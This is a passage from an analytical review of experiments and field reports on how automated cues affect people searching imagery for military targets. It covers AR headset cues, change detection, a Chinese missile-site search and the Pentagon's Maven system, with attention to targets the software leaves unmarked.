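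The cues helped people find the ordinary targets but drew their attention away from the device. People were more likely to detect expected targets than unexpected ones, regardless of priority, so telling them that the device mattered most did not make up for its rarity. They found the device more often when the arrow and marker moved with the scene than when both stayed at fixed positions on the display.

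This is closer to the full test of subsequent-search misses than most laboratory work, because the scene has a second target and the first may or may not have a cue. But the uncued target was one that people had less reason to expect, as in the doctoral projects by Nicoll and Warden, so the result does not show how often people would miss another ordinary target.

Less reliable cues seem to reduce the effect. In *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays*, Yeh (2000) reports that when cues were only partly reliable, people found more of the unexpected targets that appeared with a cued object. *Display signaling in augmented reality* (Yeh and Wickens, 2001) describes an experiment of this type, in which 16 military personnel piloted an unmanned aircraft and searched for camouflaged targets, using cues that were right either always or 75% of the time. The finding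 agrees with the letter experiments at Sandia, where people using weaker models caught more of the models' misses. A worse detector isn't necessarily better overall, because it also leaves more targets uncued.

In *The Effects of Highlighting, Validity, and Feature Type on Air-to-Ground Target Acquisition*, Conejo (1998) studied people matching a map to the view from an aircraft. Highlighting was meant to mark the target on the map but was correct only 60% of the time. Correct highlighting gave no significant benefit over no highlighting, and wrong highlighting reduced performance. A second highlight, which always marked a nearby landmark correctly, did not make up for the loss. Conejo advised against highlighting targets unless its accuracy could be guaranteed. This advice is sensible for a detector that is wrong 40% of the time on a task people already do well, but it is too strict as a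 general rule, because most detectors make some errors and other experiments have found net gains from imperfect cues.

### Video from small unmanned aircraft

In *Target Acquisition Involving Multiple Unmanned Air Vehicles*, Carretta, Patzek and colleagues (2009) tested cues on moving images. Eighteen civilian and military employees at an Air Force base watched simulated video from one, two or four small aircraft following roads through a town. Each five-minute video passed over 250 parked vehicles. The ten targets among them were sport-utility vehicles with the tailgate open.

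One group of six had no cues. A second group had a detector that marked nine of the ten targets and two other vehicles. The third group's detector marked six targets and five other vehicles. All the groups found between 94% and 96% of the targets, and the cues did not reduce reported workload. False alarms were rare throughout.

The task was probably too easy for cues to help. In another experiment in the same programme, people found only about 75% of targets in real video from a small aircraft, so real footage would have left more room for improvement. Carretta and colleagues also point out that people had to keep watching every screen to notice the marks, so the cues did not save them any searching. They suggest using sounds or vibration to direct attention to the right screen.

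The high scores still limit how many unmarked targets people could have missed. The weaker detector left four of every ten targets unmarked, but the group using it found 94.6% of all targets, so they must have found at least 86% of the unmarked ones. With four videos at once, the group's overall hit rate was 89.6%, which implies that they found at least 74% of the unmarked targets, compared with 91% of all targets for the group without cues. The cues could therefore have caused a moderate loss when people were busy, but not the very large losses that some of the mammogram experiments found.

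This result applies to targets that are easy to recognise. An open tailgate is a small detail, but people knew what to look for and had seen pictures of it. A camouflaged vehicle of an unfamiliar type would be much easier to overlook. With only six people in each group, differences in skill could also have hidden an effect of the cues.

According to Carretta and colleagues, Janson and co-workers (1998) found that cues made operators viewing infrared images more confident but not more accurate. See and colleagues found the same with radar images. The two experiments came from overlapping teams but used different sensors, so the rise in confidence does not seem to be specific to radar.

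### Following an arrow to the wrong object

More recent experiments show cues on headsets that overlay computer graphics on the real world. In *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support* (Warden, Wickens and colleagues, 2023), 56 students searched a room for one of 48 small objects made of coloured toy blocks. They studied a picture of the object for five seconds, then searched unaided or with one of three cues: an arrow pointing to the object, a small map showing its location, or a picture of it that stayed on the display.

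For half the students, the cue was wrong on 17% of trials. Accuracy with the arrow fell from 89% when it was right to 13% when it was wrong, and accuracy with the picture fell from 80% to 43%. The arrow was the fastest and most accurate aid when right, but also one of the two that misled students most when wrong. Students slowed down when a cue was wrong, which suggests that they sometimes noticed a problem but chose the indicated object anyway.

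The large drop to 13% reflects accepted false alarms, not missed uncued targets. When the cue was wrong, the real target was absent from the room, and the cue indicated a similar object that differed in two features. The correct response was to report the target missing. Students who instead accepted the cued object made the same error as an analyst who takes a boxed farm truck for a military one. Some may also have misremembered the target, since only the picture cue let them check it during the search. Each student saw only two such trials with each kind of cue.

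By contrast, Warden's later experiments found only a trend towards missing an important uncued target. The two results suggest that cues mislead people more reliably about the cued object than about the rest of the scene. This may be because people readily accept a cue on a similar object, while an uncued target can still attract their attention.

Military training may help people resist wrong advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with members of the public on an identification task. Participants answered, saw advice from an AI system, and could then change their answer. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on its advice 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the public. They did not show a similar advantage in following correct advice that contradicted them. The experiment measured only errors from accepting advice, so cadets could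 still be as likely as others to miss something the system failed to mention.

### Why uncued misses remain unmeasured

Nearly all of these experiments discouraged participants from giving up on an image. Observers in the experiment by See and colleagues knew that every image contained a launcher and had to click somewhere. The Israeli analysts saw scenes full of objects, and every simulated video contained ten targets. By contrast, an analyst who finds no boxes in an empty stretch of desert can close the image. If missing cues do most of their harm by encouraging analysts to do this, these experiments will have underestimated the harm.

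Inexperience could have the opposite effect. In the radar and video experiments, only the Israeli analysts read such images professionally. The other participants had less knowledge with which to judge a detector's output, much like the novices in the cooling-tower experiment, who deferred to wrong boxes when specialists did not. The soft-highlighting experiments also relied on online volunteers to search satellite photographs. It is therefore unclear whether working analysts would miss more or fewer uncued targets than these participants did.

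None of the participants had time to learn a particular detector's pattern of errors. See and colleagues' observers finished in an hour and a half, and the Israeli analysts saw 36 scenes with cues, divided among three levels of precision. Most of the detectors were also simulated, and the researchers chose their errors. Real detectors tend to fail repeatedly on the same kinds of target, such as vehicles under nets or beside buildings, and an analyst could learn to search for those without help.

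Klausmann, Peinspipp-Byma and colleagues (1999) showed that larger studies of specialists are possible. In *Assessment of machine-assisted target detection*, they tested vehicle detection with more than 40 military photo interpreters and over 100 real images. They aimed to measure how usable a detector was and to work out what it required of displays and training, not to isolate the vehicles it missed.

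Isolating them would take fewer people. If 12 analysts each searched for 40 uncued targets with the detector on and 40 equally difficult ones with it off, each hit rate would be based on 480 judgements. The difference between the two rates would have a standard error of about 3 percentage points from chance alone, and variation between analysts and images would add to it. That is precise enough to detect a loss of 15 or 20 points. The scenes would also need enough cued targets and empty ground for the analysts to use the detector as they would at work.

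## Experiments on finding changes between repeat images

An analyst who monitors one site for weeks can compare each new image with earlier ones. A launcher that is hard to recognise in a single image may stand out as the only object that has arrived since the last pass. But people are poor at noticing differences between two images, so analysts use special displays and change-detection software. This software cues places that differ, whether or not they look like targets.

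### Change blindness

People usually notice a change because it produces a flicker of motion that draws their attention. If a blank screen, a glance away or a cut in a film hides that motion, they can miss large changes in plain view. Psychologists call this change blindness.

Rensink, O'Regan and Clark (1997), in *To See or Not to See*, tested how well viewers spot changes between images, using 48 colour photographs. Each had an altered copy in which one object or area changed colour, moved, appeared or disappeared. The screen showed the original twice and then the altered copy twice, each time for 240 milliseconds followed by an 80-millisecond blank. This cycle repeated until the viewer spotted the change or a minute had passed. Ten people took part in each experiment, and they knew what types of change to expect.

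Without the blanks, people found the change in 0.9 seconds on average. With the blanks, they took 4.7 seconds if the change affected something people tended to mention when describing the scene, and 10.9 seconds if it affected something nobody mentioned. Some changes took more than 50 seconds to find.

People found the changes much faster after reading a word or two naming the right part of the scene, so the changing objects were not hard to see. When half of the cues named the wrong part, the wrong cues slowed people slightly, but the effect was not statistically significant. Every photograph had a change and people could keep looking for a minute, so this experiment is weak evidence about whether a wrong cue makes people give up.

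Rensink and colleagues conclude that people see an object change only while they are attending to it. They review earlier experiments with brief displays, in which people performed as if they were monitoring four or five items. An analyst comparing two images of a depot with 200 vehicles would therefore have to check a few vehicles at a time.

Placing the images side by side makes changes harder to find, because the analyst's eyes have to move between them, which hides the apparent motion a change produces just as a blank does. Alternating the images in the same place makes the motion visible again, provided that they line up and nothing appears between them. A viewer that goes blank while loading the second image would hide it again.

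### Side by side or alternating

*A Study of Photointerpreter Performance in Change Discrimination* (Klingberg, Kraft and Elworth, 1963) compared the two displays for the US Air Force. In the alternating display, each photograph appeared for about a third of a second at a time. The participants were Boeing employees, some of whom had training or experience in photo interpretation.

| Experiment | Changes found, side by side and alternating | False changes per pair | Time per pair |
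|---|---|---|---|
| I: both groups | 17% and 39% | 0.36 and 0.87 | 205 s and 160 s |
| II: no experience | 48% and 53% | 1.51 and 1.68 | 167 s and 143 s |
| II: experienced | 42% and 50% | 1.18 and 0.93 | 160 s and 128 s |
| III: both groups | 37% and 35% | 0.33 and 0.27 | 101 s and 93 s |

In the first experiment, 24 people searched 36 pairs of photographs in which an artist had made 54 changes, such as adding or enlarging a building. Both photographs in a pair came from the same flight, so the only other differences were due to the camera's position. Alternating the photographs more than doubled both the changes found and the false reports. With either display, about 40% of the reported changes were real. Alternation therefore seems to have helped people find changes, because if it had only made them more willing to report changes, the extra reports would probably have been less accurate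 than the rest.

Experienced interpreters found no more changes than inexperienced ones, but they were better at identifying what had changed. They were right about 86% of the changes they found, compared with 70% for the inexperienced interpreters.

Alternating the photographs helped less when they came from different dates. In the second experiment, the photographs in most pairs were taken years apart, and people had to report only changes to a specified type of object, such as non-residential buildings. They still worked faster with alternating photographs, but the planned analysis showed no significant difference in how many changes they found. A second analysis did show one for the inexperienced group. In the third experiment, with photographs taken 5 to 15 months apart, alternation made no measurable difference.

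Klingberg and colleagues suggest that irrelevant changes cancel the benefit, since everything that differs between the photographs seems to move. But the third experiment is weak evidence for this. People were looking for antiaircraft sites, and every site had either appeared or disappeared between the two dates, so they could report any site they saw without comparing the photographs.

A more recent experiment with 12 untrained volunteers supports the explanation. In aerial photographs taken years apart and full of irrelevant changes, the volunteers found 85% of the relevant changes when the images alternated and 80% when they were side by side, which was not a significant difference. In image pairs with few irrelevant changes, they found significantly more with alternation and took up to half as long.

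### How software finds changes

Before their main experiments, Klingberg and his co-workers tried superimposing a positive of one photograph on a negative of the other, so that unchanged areas blended into grey. This worked well with simple shapes. With aerial photographs, people found fewer changes than when they viewed the two photographs side by side, because the leftover differences formed meaningless shapes that hid the relevant ones. Even when both photographs were taken from the same position, people made 1.2 false reports per pair, compared with 0.1 side by side.

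Software for change detection performs a similar subtraction with more corrections:

1. **Align the images.** The software shifts, rotates and stretches one image until fixed points, such as road junctions, coincide. NCSU GeoForAll Lab's *UAS Change Detection Methods*, a university lecture on drone imagery, calls accurate alignment the foundation of reliable change detection.
2. **Correct for light and season.** It matches the brightness and contrast of the two images, and may discount areas of vegetation that change through the year.
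3. **Compare them.** The simplest method subtracts the brightness of each pixel in one image from that of the same pixel in the other. Newer methods compare learned features, which are numbers that a neural network uses to describe the shapes and textures in each patch. These can be less sensitive to lighting.
4. **Apply a threshold.** The software marks places where the difference exceeds a set value, and often discards very small patches. The result is a change mask, which a display can lay over either image.

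Radar allows a more sensitive comparison called coherent change detection, which measures how closely the fine structure of the radar echoes matches between passes. It can reveal footprints and tyre tracks that barely alter the brightness of the image. It can also detect changes that are irrelevant to the analyst, such as those possibly caused by sheep in one airborne test.

Another approach is to run an object detector on each image and compare the results. Nearmap's *Detecting change with AI parcel data*, documentation for a commercial aerial-imagery service, explains that this method tolerates small shifts in position and differences in lighting. But checking only for objects that have appeared or disappeared misses subtler changes, such as a solar array growing from 10 panels to 20.

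The detector's misses can also become false changes. If a detector finds 90% of vehicles in each image and its errors are independent between images, it will find a parked vehicle in only one of the two images 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). Among 1,000 vehicles that never moved, that would produce about 180 false arrivals and departures. The real number would probably be lower, because a detector tends to miss the same hard-to-detect vehicles in both images.

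### False changes and lost ones

Shadows move with the sun, and tall objects appear to lean in different directions when the camera's angle changes. If one image shows a 20-metre building from directly overhead and the other shows it from 10 degrees to the side, its roof shifts by about 3.5 metres relative to the ground. Aligning the images at ground level does not remove this shift. Saur and Bartelsen (2015), in *Experimental application of simulation tools for evaluating UAV video change detection*, list this effect and differences in vegetation among those that software for drone video has to suppress. Crops cause a different problem because a harvested field really has changed, so marking it is correct but usually useless.

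Suppressing these marks can also remove real targets. Suppose a newly arrived truck is 30 brightness levels lighter than the ground it covers, and a moving shadow changes the ground's brightness by 60. A threshold of 40 marks the shadow but misses the truck, while a threshold of 20 marks both. Software that ignores differences beside tall buildings, because their roofs appear to shift between images, could also ignore a vehicle parked against a wall. If one truck leaves and a similar one parks in the same spot, there may be no difference to detect. Comparing the two images also cannot reveal a vehicle that arrived after the first pass and left before the second.

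### Searching with change cues

The 12 volunteers who compared alternating and side-by-side images also used change masks. The masks came from a detector that Saur and Krüger (2016) describe in *Change Detection in UAV Video Mosaics Combining a Feature Based Approach*. The detector compares drone videos taken a few hours apart to find changes such as recently parked vehicles. With still images, the volunteers searched unaided and then switched on the mask to check their answers. With video clips of about four seconds, they watched each pair first without the mask and then with it.

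| Video clips | Changes found | Reported changes that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Side by side, no mask | 51% | 67% |
| Side by side, with mask | 76% | 80% |
| Alternating, no mask | 56% | 78% |
| Alternating, with mask | 84% | 90% |

The mask also improved performance with still images, where volunteers found up to 95% of changes when the images alternated and up to 86% when they were side by side. However, volunteers used the mask only on a second look, and nobody looked twice without it. A second viewing of a four-second clip would probably help even without the mask.

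The published results do not separate the changes the mask marked from those it missed. As with other delayed cues, searching before seeing the mask may also have limited any harm to the detection of unmarked changes.

Klingberg, Elworth and Epstein (1969), in *Change Detection in Aerial Photo Coverage as Influenced by Methods of Comparison*, tested cues made by people. Sixty-four US Army student interpreters looked for military vehicles that had arrived, left or moved between two photographs. Some received an earlier photograph on which an interpreter had marked the vehicles. Others received an unmarked earlier photograph, or only a drawing and a written report. In a fourth arrangement, interpreters listed the vehicles in each photograph separately, and the researchers simulated a computer that compared the two lists.

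| Information about the earlier photograph | Changes found in 5 minutes | In 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Unmarked photograph | 37% | 64% |
| Photograph with an interpreter's marks | 40% | 62% |
| Drawing and written report | 28% | 49% |
| Separate lists, compared by computer | 66% | 68% |

The marks gave no consistent benefit. With five minutes per pair, students new to the area found 32% of changes with marks and 22% without. Students who had interpreted the earlier photographs the day before found 49% with marks and 51% without. Each of these groups had only four students, and the results do not show how often students found vehicles that the earlier interpreter had failed to mark.

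Comparing lists found the most changes in five minutes, but the interpreters had read the earlier photographs without a time limit. That extra time would have helped most with vehicles that had left, which appeared only in the earlier photographs. Across all the arrangements, students missed 53% of the vehicles that had left and 27% of those that had arrived. The spot a vehicle has left may look like ordinary ground in the new image, so a change cue could help most with departures.

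*Using Eye Tracking Metrics and Visual Saliency Maps to Assess Image Utility* reports an experiment by Matzen, Haass and colleagues. Eight working radar analysts, eight other people who regularly worked with radar images (mostly engineers) and eight novices searched 20 scenes, half of which contained a target change. Each scene appeared as an ordinary radar image beside an image made by coherent change detection.

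The analysts judged 74% of scenes correctly, the experienced non-analysts 70% and the novices 57%, where guessing would give 50%. The analysts were also the fastest, taking 9.5 seconds per scene against 22.4 for the novices. Novices looked more at the area around a target when it was conspicuous, but conspicuousness did not predict where the analysts looked. Training therefore seems to help people ignore eye-catching but irrelevant parts of a change image. But everyone had the change image throughout, so the experiment doesn't show how much the image helped, or whether it made anyone overlook changes it failed to reveal.

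There is therefore very little evidence on uncued changes. None of these experiments measured whether people using the software miss more of the changes it fails to mark than people working without it.

### Why a change cue is not an object cue

Object cues in single images and change cues fail in different places, even when both detectors work as intended.

| On the ground | Object detector | Change detector |
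|---|---|---|
| A launcher arrives between passes | Marks it | Marks it |
| A launcher stays in place | Marks it | No mark |
| A launcher leaves | No mark | Marks the empty ground |
| Someone digs a trench, which the object detector was not trained to find | No mark | Marks it |
| A farmer harvests a field | No mark | Marks the field |

The main advantage of a change detector is that it can mark a target nobody trained it to find, such as the trench, but it also marks irrelevant changes, such as the harvested field. Suppose the software marks 200 places, of which 150 have really changed and three contain something the analyst needs to report. Cue precision is 75% if every real change counts and 1.5% if only relevant ones do. An analyst who has dismissed dozens of correct but irrelevant marks may dismiss the next one too quickly, much as radiologists dismissed correct CAD marks.

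The absence of a mark from a change detector is evidence that nothing has changed, which may be all the analyst needs to know, but it is not evidence that no target is present. Suppose an area contains ten launchers, four of which were in the same places during both passes. A change detector that marks 90% of arrivals will mark an average of 5.4 of the ten. The reader in the earlier break-even example found 70% of targets unaided, 80% of cued targets and 40% of uncued ones. With this detector, that reader would find only about 62% of the launchers.

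If an analyst overlooks a target, such as a launcher, in the first image of a site, later comparisons will not mark it for as long as it stays where it is. Analysts who rely on change cues therefore need to search the whole first image, and to search the whole site again from time to time.

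## Field tests and military use of analyst-confirmed detections

In much military and satellite work, a neural network now scans video or wide areas of ground and marks possible targets, and a person accepts or rejects each mark. There is too much imagery for people to search it all. In 2022, the chief technology officer of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS, a Washington research institute, that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images (CSIS, *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*). If analysts look only at the marked places, they cannot find any target the detector misses.

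### A search for missile sites in China

Marcum, Davis and colleagues (2017), in *Rapid broad area search and detection of Chinese surface-to-air missile sites*, tested this arrangement on about 94,000 square kilometres of southeastern China. A typical site has four to six launch pads in a ring around a command post. An open-source list gave 14 sites in the area, and people taking part in the test found two more. The search had four steps:

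1. **Scan.** A network trained on 94 Chinese sites outside the area scored about 19.7 million overlapping image squares, each 256 metres across.
2. **Apply a threshold.** The software kept the 9,278 squares that scored at least 99%.
3. **Cluster.** It merged neighbouring detections into about 2,100 candidate sites and discarded any detection that had no neighbour.
4. **Review.** A person saw each candidate in a box on a wider view, with a close-up beside it, and pressed a key to accept or reject it.

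The candidates covered 136 square kilometres, or 0.15% of the ground the network had scanned. Four novices and two people with at least 1,000 hours of experience with such imagery reviewed them. For comparison, three students with 500 to 900 hours of experience searched the whole area unaided.

| | Students, unaided | Novices, with network | Experienced reviewers, with network |
|---|---|---|---|
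| Average time | 59.9 hours | 42 minutes | 43 minutes |
| Sites each person found, of 16 | 15, 12, 14 | 15, 15, 11, 14 | 15, 15 |
| False reports, whole group | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Average hit rate | 85% | 86% | 94% |
| F1 | 90.0% | 89.9% | 96.8% |

The network scanned only about 88,640 square kilometres because the images of the remaining land were too coarse. After adjusting for the difference in area, Marcum and colleagues calculated that the novices were 81 times faster than the students. This comparison excludes computer time, which was about 23 hours to prepare the training images and train the network, and another 13 to scan the area.

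F1 combines the hit rate with the share of a person's reports that are correct:

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

A novice with 15 hits, one false alarm and one miss has an F1 score of 30/32, or 93.8%. The formula gives a miss and a false alarm equal weight, although overlooking a missile site could lead to the loss of an aircraft and a false report may only require a second look. The nearly equal F1 scores are also less precise than they appear, because they come from three students and four novices who each found between 11 and 15 sites. The experienced reviewers' scores are weaker evidence still, because one of the two reviewers was a co-author who had studied the open-source list to prepare the briefing materials.

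### Sites never shown and sites rejected

The four novices made nine misses. Four of these were the same site, which none of them saw because the clustering step had discarded it. The network had given the site a score of 99.999%, but no neighbouring square passed the threshold. In the other five misses, the site appeared on the screen and a novice rejected it. One novice made four of these five rejections.

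All three unaided students found the site that the software discarded, which the novices never saw. On the other 15 sites, the novices accepted 92% (55 of 60 chances), while the students found 84% (38 of 45). The novices' advantage on those 15 sites almost exactly offset the loss of the discarded one, so the two groups' overall hit rates are very close.

The novices recognised most of the real sites, even though fewer than 1% of the candidates were real and the novices spent little more than a second on each. Radiologists and airport screeners dismissed far more correct marks, even though a larger share of the marks they saw were correct. This is probably because a ring of launch pads is easier to recognise in a close-up than a subtle tumour or a lump of explosive.

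Smaller objects are harder for people to find. In an online experiment, 417 volunteers searched satellite images for objects such as aircraft, ships, vehicles and storage tanks, without help from software. They found 68% of the targets, and 34% of their marks were wrong, which gives an F1 of about 67%. The targets they found averaged about 139 pixels across, and those they missed averaged about 83. In a follow-up experiment, volunteers found fewer targets when the colours differed from those in the example picture.

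These volunteers were untrained and spent a median of eight seconds on each image, so trained analysts should do better. But the results suggest that a reviewer would wrongly reject more vehicles than missile sites. At the one-metre resolution that Marcum and colleagues used, a missile site could be up to 250 pixels across, while a truck would cover only a few.

### What Maven's users see and confirm

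The best-known military system of this kind is Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to find objects in drone video. Its detections now feed the Maven Smart System, a map-based program built mainly by the software company Palantir. According to CSIS, the software draws a yellow box around each potential target in live drone or satellite video, and analysts are responsible for checking the labels. A user can then select a target, compare available weapons and order a strike from the same screen.

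*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the system in exercises. The software highlighted images for intelligence analysts to review, commanders chose targets, and analysts examined the damage after units fired. About 20 people matched the performance of an Iraq War targeting cell of more than 2,000. Army leaders hoped to reach 1,000 decisions an hour. If 20 people shared those decisions equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

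Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports that every US regional command now has the system and that the Pentagon plans to give it stable long-term funding. CSIS estimates that the system has roughly 80,000 users.

Confirmation can become a formality at this scale. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, reviews a book on Maven by the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson, in which an officer describes agreeing with the software, "Accept. Accept. Accept." Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that the pace is eroding people's ability to verify targets. The most direct danger is accepting false detections, but people working this fast also have little time to look for targets outside the software's boxes.

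### Published accuracy figures

Much of the public information about Maven's accuracy comes from Manson's interviews with people who built or used it rather than from official test reports. Kraus writes that in Somalia, where the military first used Maven in late 2017, more than half of its early detections were wrong. The special operations troops there initially found it useless and disconnected it.

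*Point, click, destroy* (2026), another review of Manson's book, reports that the models' success rate fell from 70% in Afghanistan to 30% in the Philippines, where people stood out less against green jungle than they had against dusty ground. The review does not define success. If the figures are hit rates, the share of targets left without a box rose from 30% to 70%. The reader in the earlier break-even example, who found 70% of targets unaided, would then find 68% with the detector at its Afghanistan hit rate and 52% at its Philippines hit rate. If the figures are instead cue precision, they do not measure missed targets.

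Maven also struggled in Ukraine with snow and with tanks that had lost their turrets. In the podcast interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson says the Americans gathered more satellite images and had companies retrain the software overnight. Probasco reports that soldiers noticed performance drop when the weather changed and worked with developers to improve it. Soldiers can notice extra false boxes, or an unboxed tank in plain view, but they are less likely to realise the software has stopped marking faint vehicles.

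Long after Maven arrived in Ukraine, it still made ten false detections per square kilometre, according to *Point, click, destroy*. At that rate, the area that Marcum and colleagues' network scanned would contain about 886,000 false detections. Rejecting them at the novices' pace would take 300 hours, over five times as long as the students' unaided search. (An unaided search for vehicles would also take much longer than one for missile sites.)

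Other reports describe the software finding what people had missed. Kraus mentions a raid in which the software detected someone hiding in bushes. *Point, click, destroy* describes an analyst who took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view just before a planned drone strike. When the team later ran Maven on the same video, it detected him in under a second.

A correct detection can still contribute to a disastrous decision. Shabibi (2026) writes in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* that during the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed. The detection did not show who was inside. By Shabibi's account, the strike that followed killed two farm workers and maimed a third. The US military rejected the survivor's claim.

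None of these examples shows how often Maven misses targets.

### Why missed targets leave no record

The software can record each time a reviewer accepts or rejects a box. The unit can then estimate cue precision by dividing the number of accepted boxes by the total reviewed. The software records nothing for a target without a box, because nobody made a decision about it. In the Chinese search, the review software logged every decision, but the discarded site was not in the log. Marcum and colleagues knew about the miss only because they had a separate list of sites.

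The log can also misclassify a reviewer's mistakes. When one novice rejected four real missile sites, the log entries would have looked the same as correctly rejected false alarms. Marcum and colleagues suggest using reviewed detections to retrain the network. If a unit did this without checking the rejections, it could train the network to ignore real sites. Retraining would also not correct the network's original misses, because no reviewer would have seen them.

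A unit that judges its detector by records of analyst-confirmed detections may make the detector worse. Suppose the detector draws 100 boxes, 40 of them on real targets. Raising the threshold leaves 50 boxes, 30 of them correct. Measured precision rises from 40% to 60% and reviewers have half as much work, but the record no longer includes ten of the real targets.

Counts of targets found have a similar limitation. Kraus reports that the 18th Airborne Corps once passed 267 possible targets to Ukraine in a single day with Maven's help, but we would also need to know how many targets were there to calculate a hit rate. A launcher that the software didn't box may still be detected if it transmits or fires, but a camouflaged launcher that does neither would remain uncounted.

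### Checks that would find missed targets

The most direct check is to have someone search a random sample of the imagery that the detector did not flag. Maxar estimates that one analyst would need about a month to search 0.1% of one day's images. If people found 200 vehicles in a sample of complete scenes and the detector had boxed 150 of them, its estimated hit rate would be 75%, with a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. That estimate would be too high if the searchers had missed some unboxed vehicles.

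Random sampling works badly when targets are very rare. At the students' pace, searching 1% of the ground outside the candidate list in China would have taken about 34 minutes and had only a 1% chance of covering the discarded site. Checking the detections that the clustering step had discarded would have been far more efficient, since there were at most about 5,100 and a novice could have checked them all in under two hours. A unit could also concentrate on places that scored just below the threshold, or on snow and other conditions in which the detector is known to perform poorly. It would still need some random checks, because a well-camouflaged target may score close to zero.

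People who check unflagged imagery will miss targets too, especially since it contains so few. Planting known targets, as airports do with fictional weapons, would make targets less rare and show how many the checkers miss. If the checkers found 60% of the planted vehicles and three real ones, the sample probably contained about five real ones. During a military exercise, a unit can also record where it parks its own vehicles, including some under nets, and then count how many the detector boxed and how many the analysts reported. Real vehicles test the detector more fairly than vehicles added to an image digitally, which may have unrealistic edges or shadows.

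It is unclear from public accounts whether any unit that uses Maven makes such checks. CSIS describes analysts validating the software's labels but does not mention reviews of unflagged imagery. That omission is weak evidence that no reviews take place, because Maven is unusually secret. Kraus notes that it has been exempt from reporters' freedom-of-information requests for years, and Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, reports that even the number of strikes it has aided is classified. Manson told Burnett and Kelly (2026) that people had assured her that errors could be controlled, and that this needed continual testing.

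In *Human-On-The-Loop*, part of a 2020 industry report, Arthur, Ayers and colleagues called for continuous evaluation of each part of a human–machine system and of the decisions the parts produce together. Three of the four authors worked at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which later took over Maven's work on imagery. The paper also warned that analysts who look at less imagery will become less sensitive to hard-to-detect signs. Regularly searching unflagged imagery would help analysts maintain that skill and show what the detector had missed.
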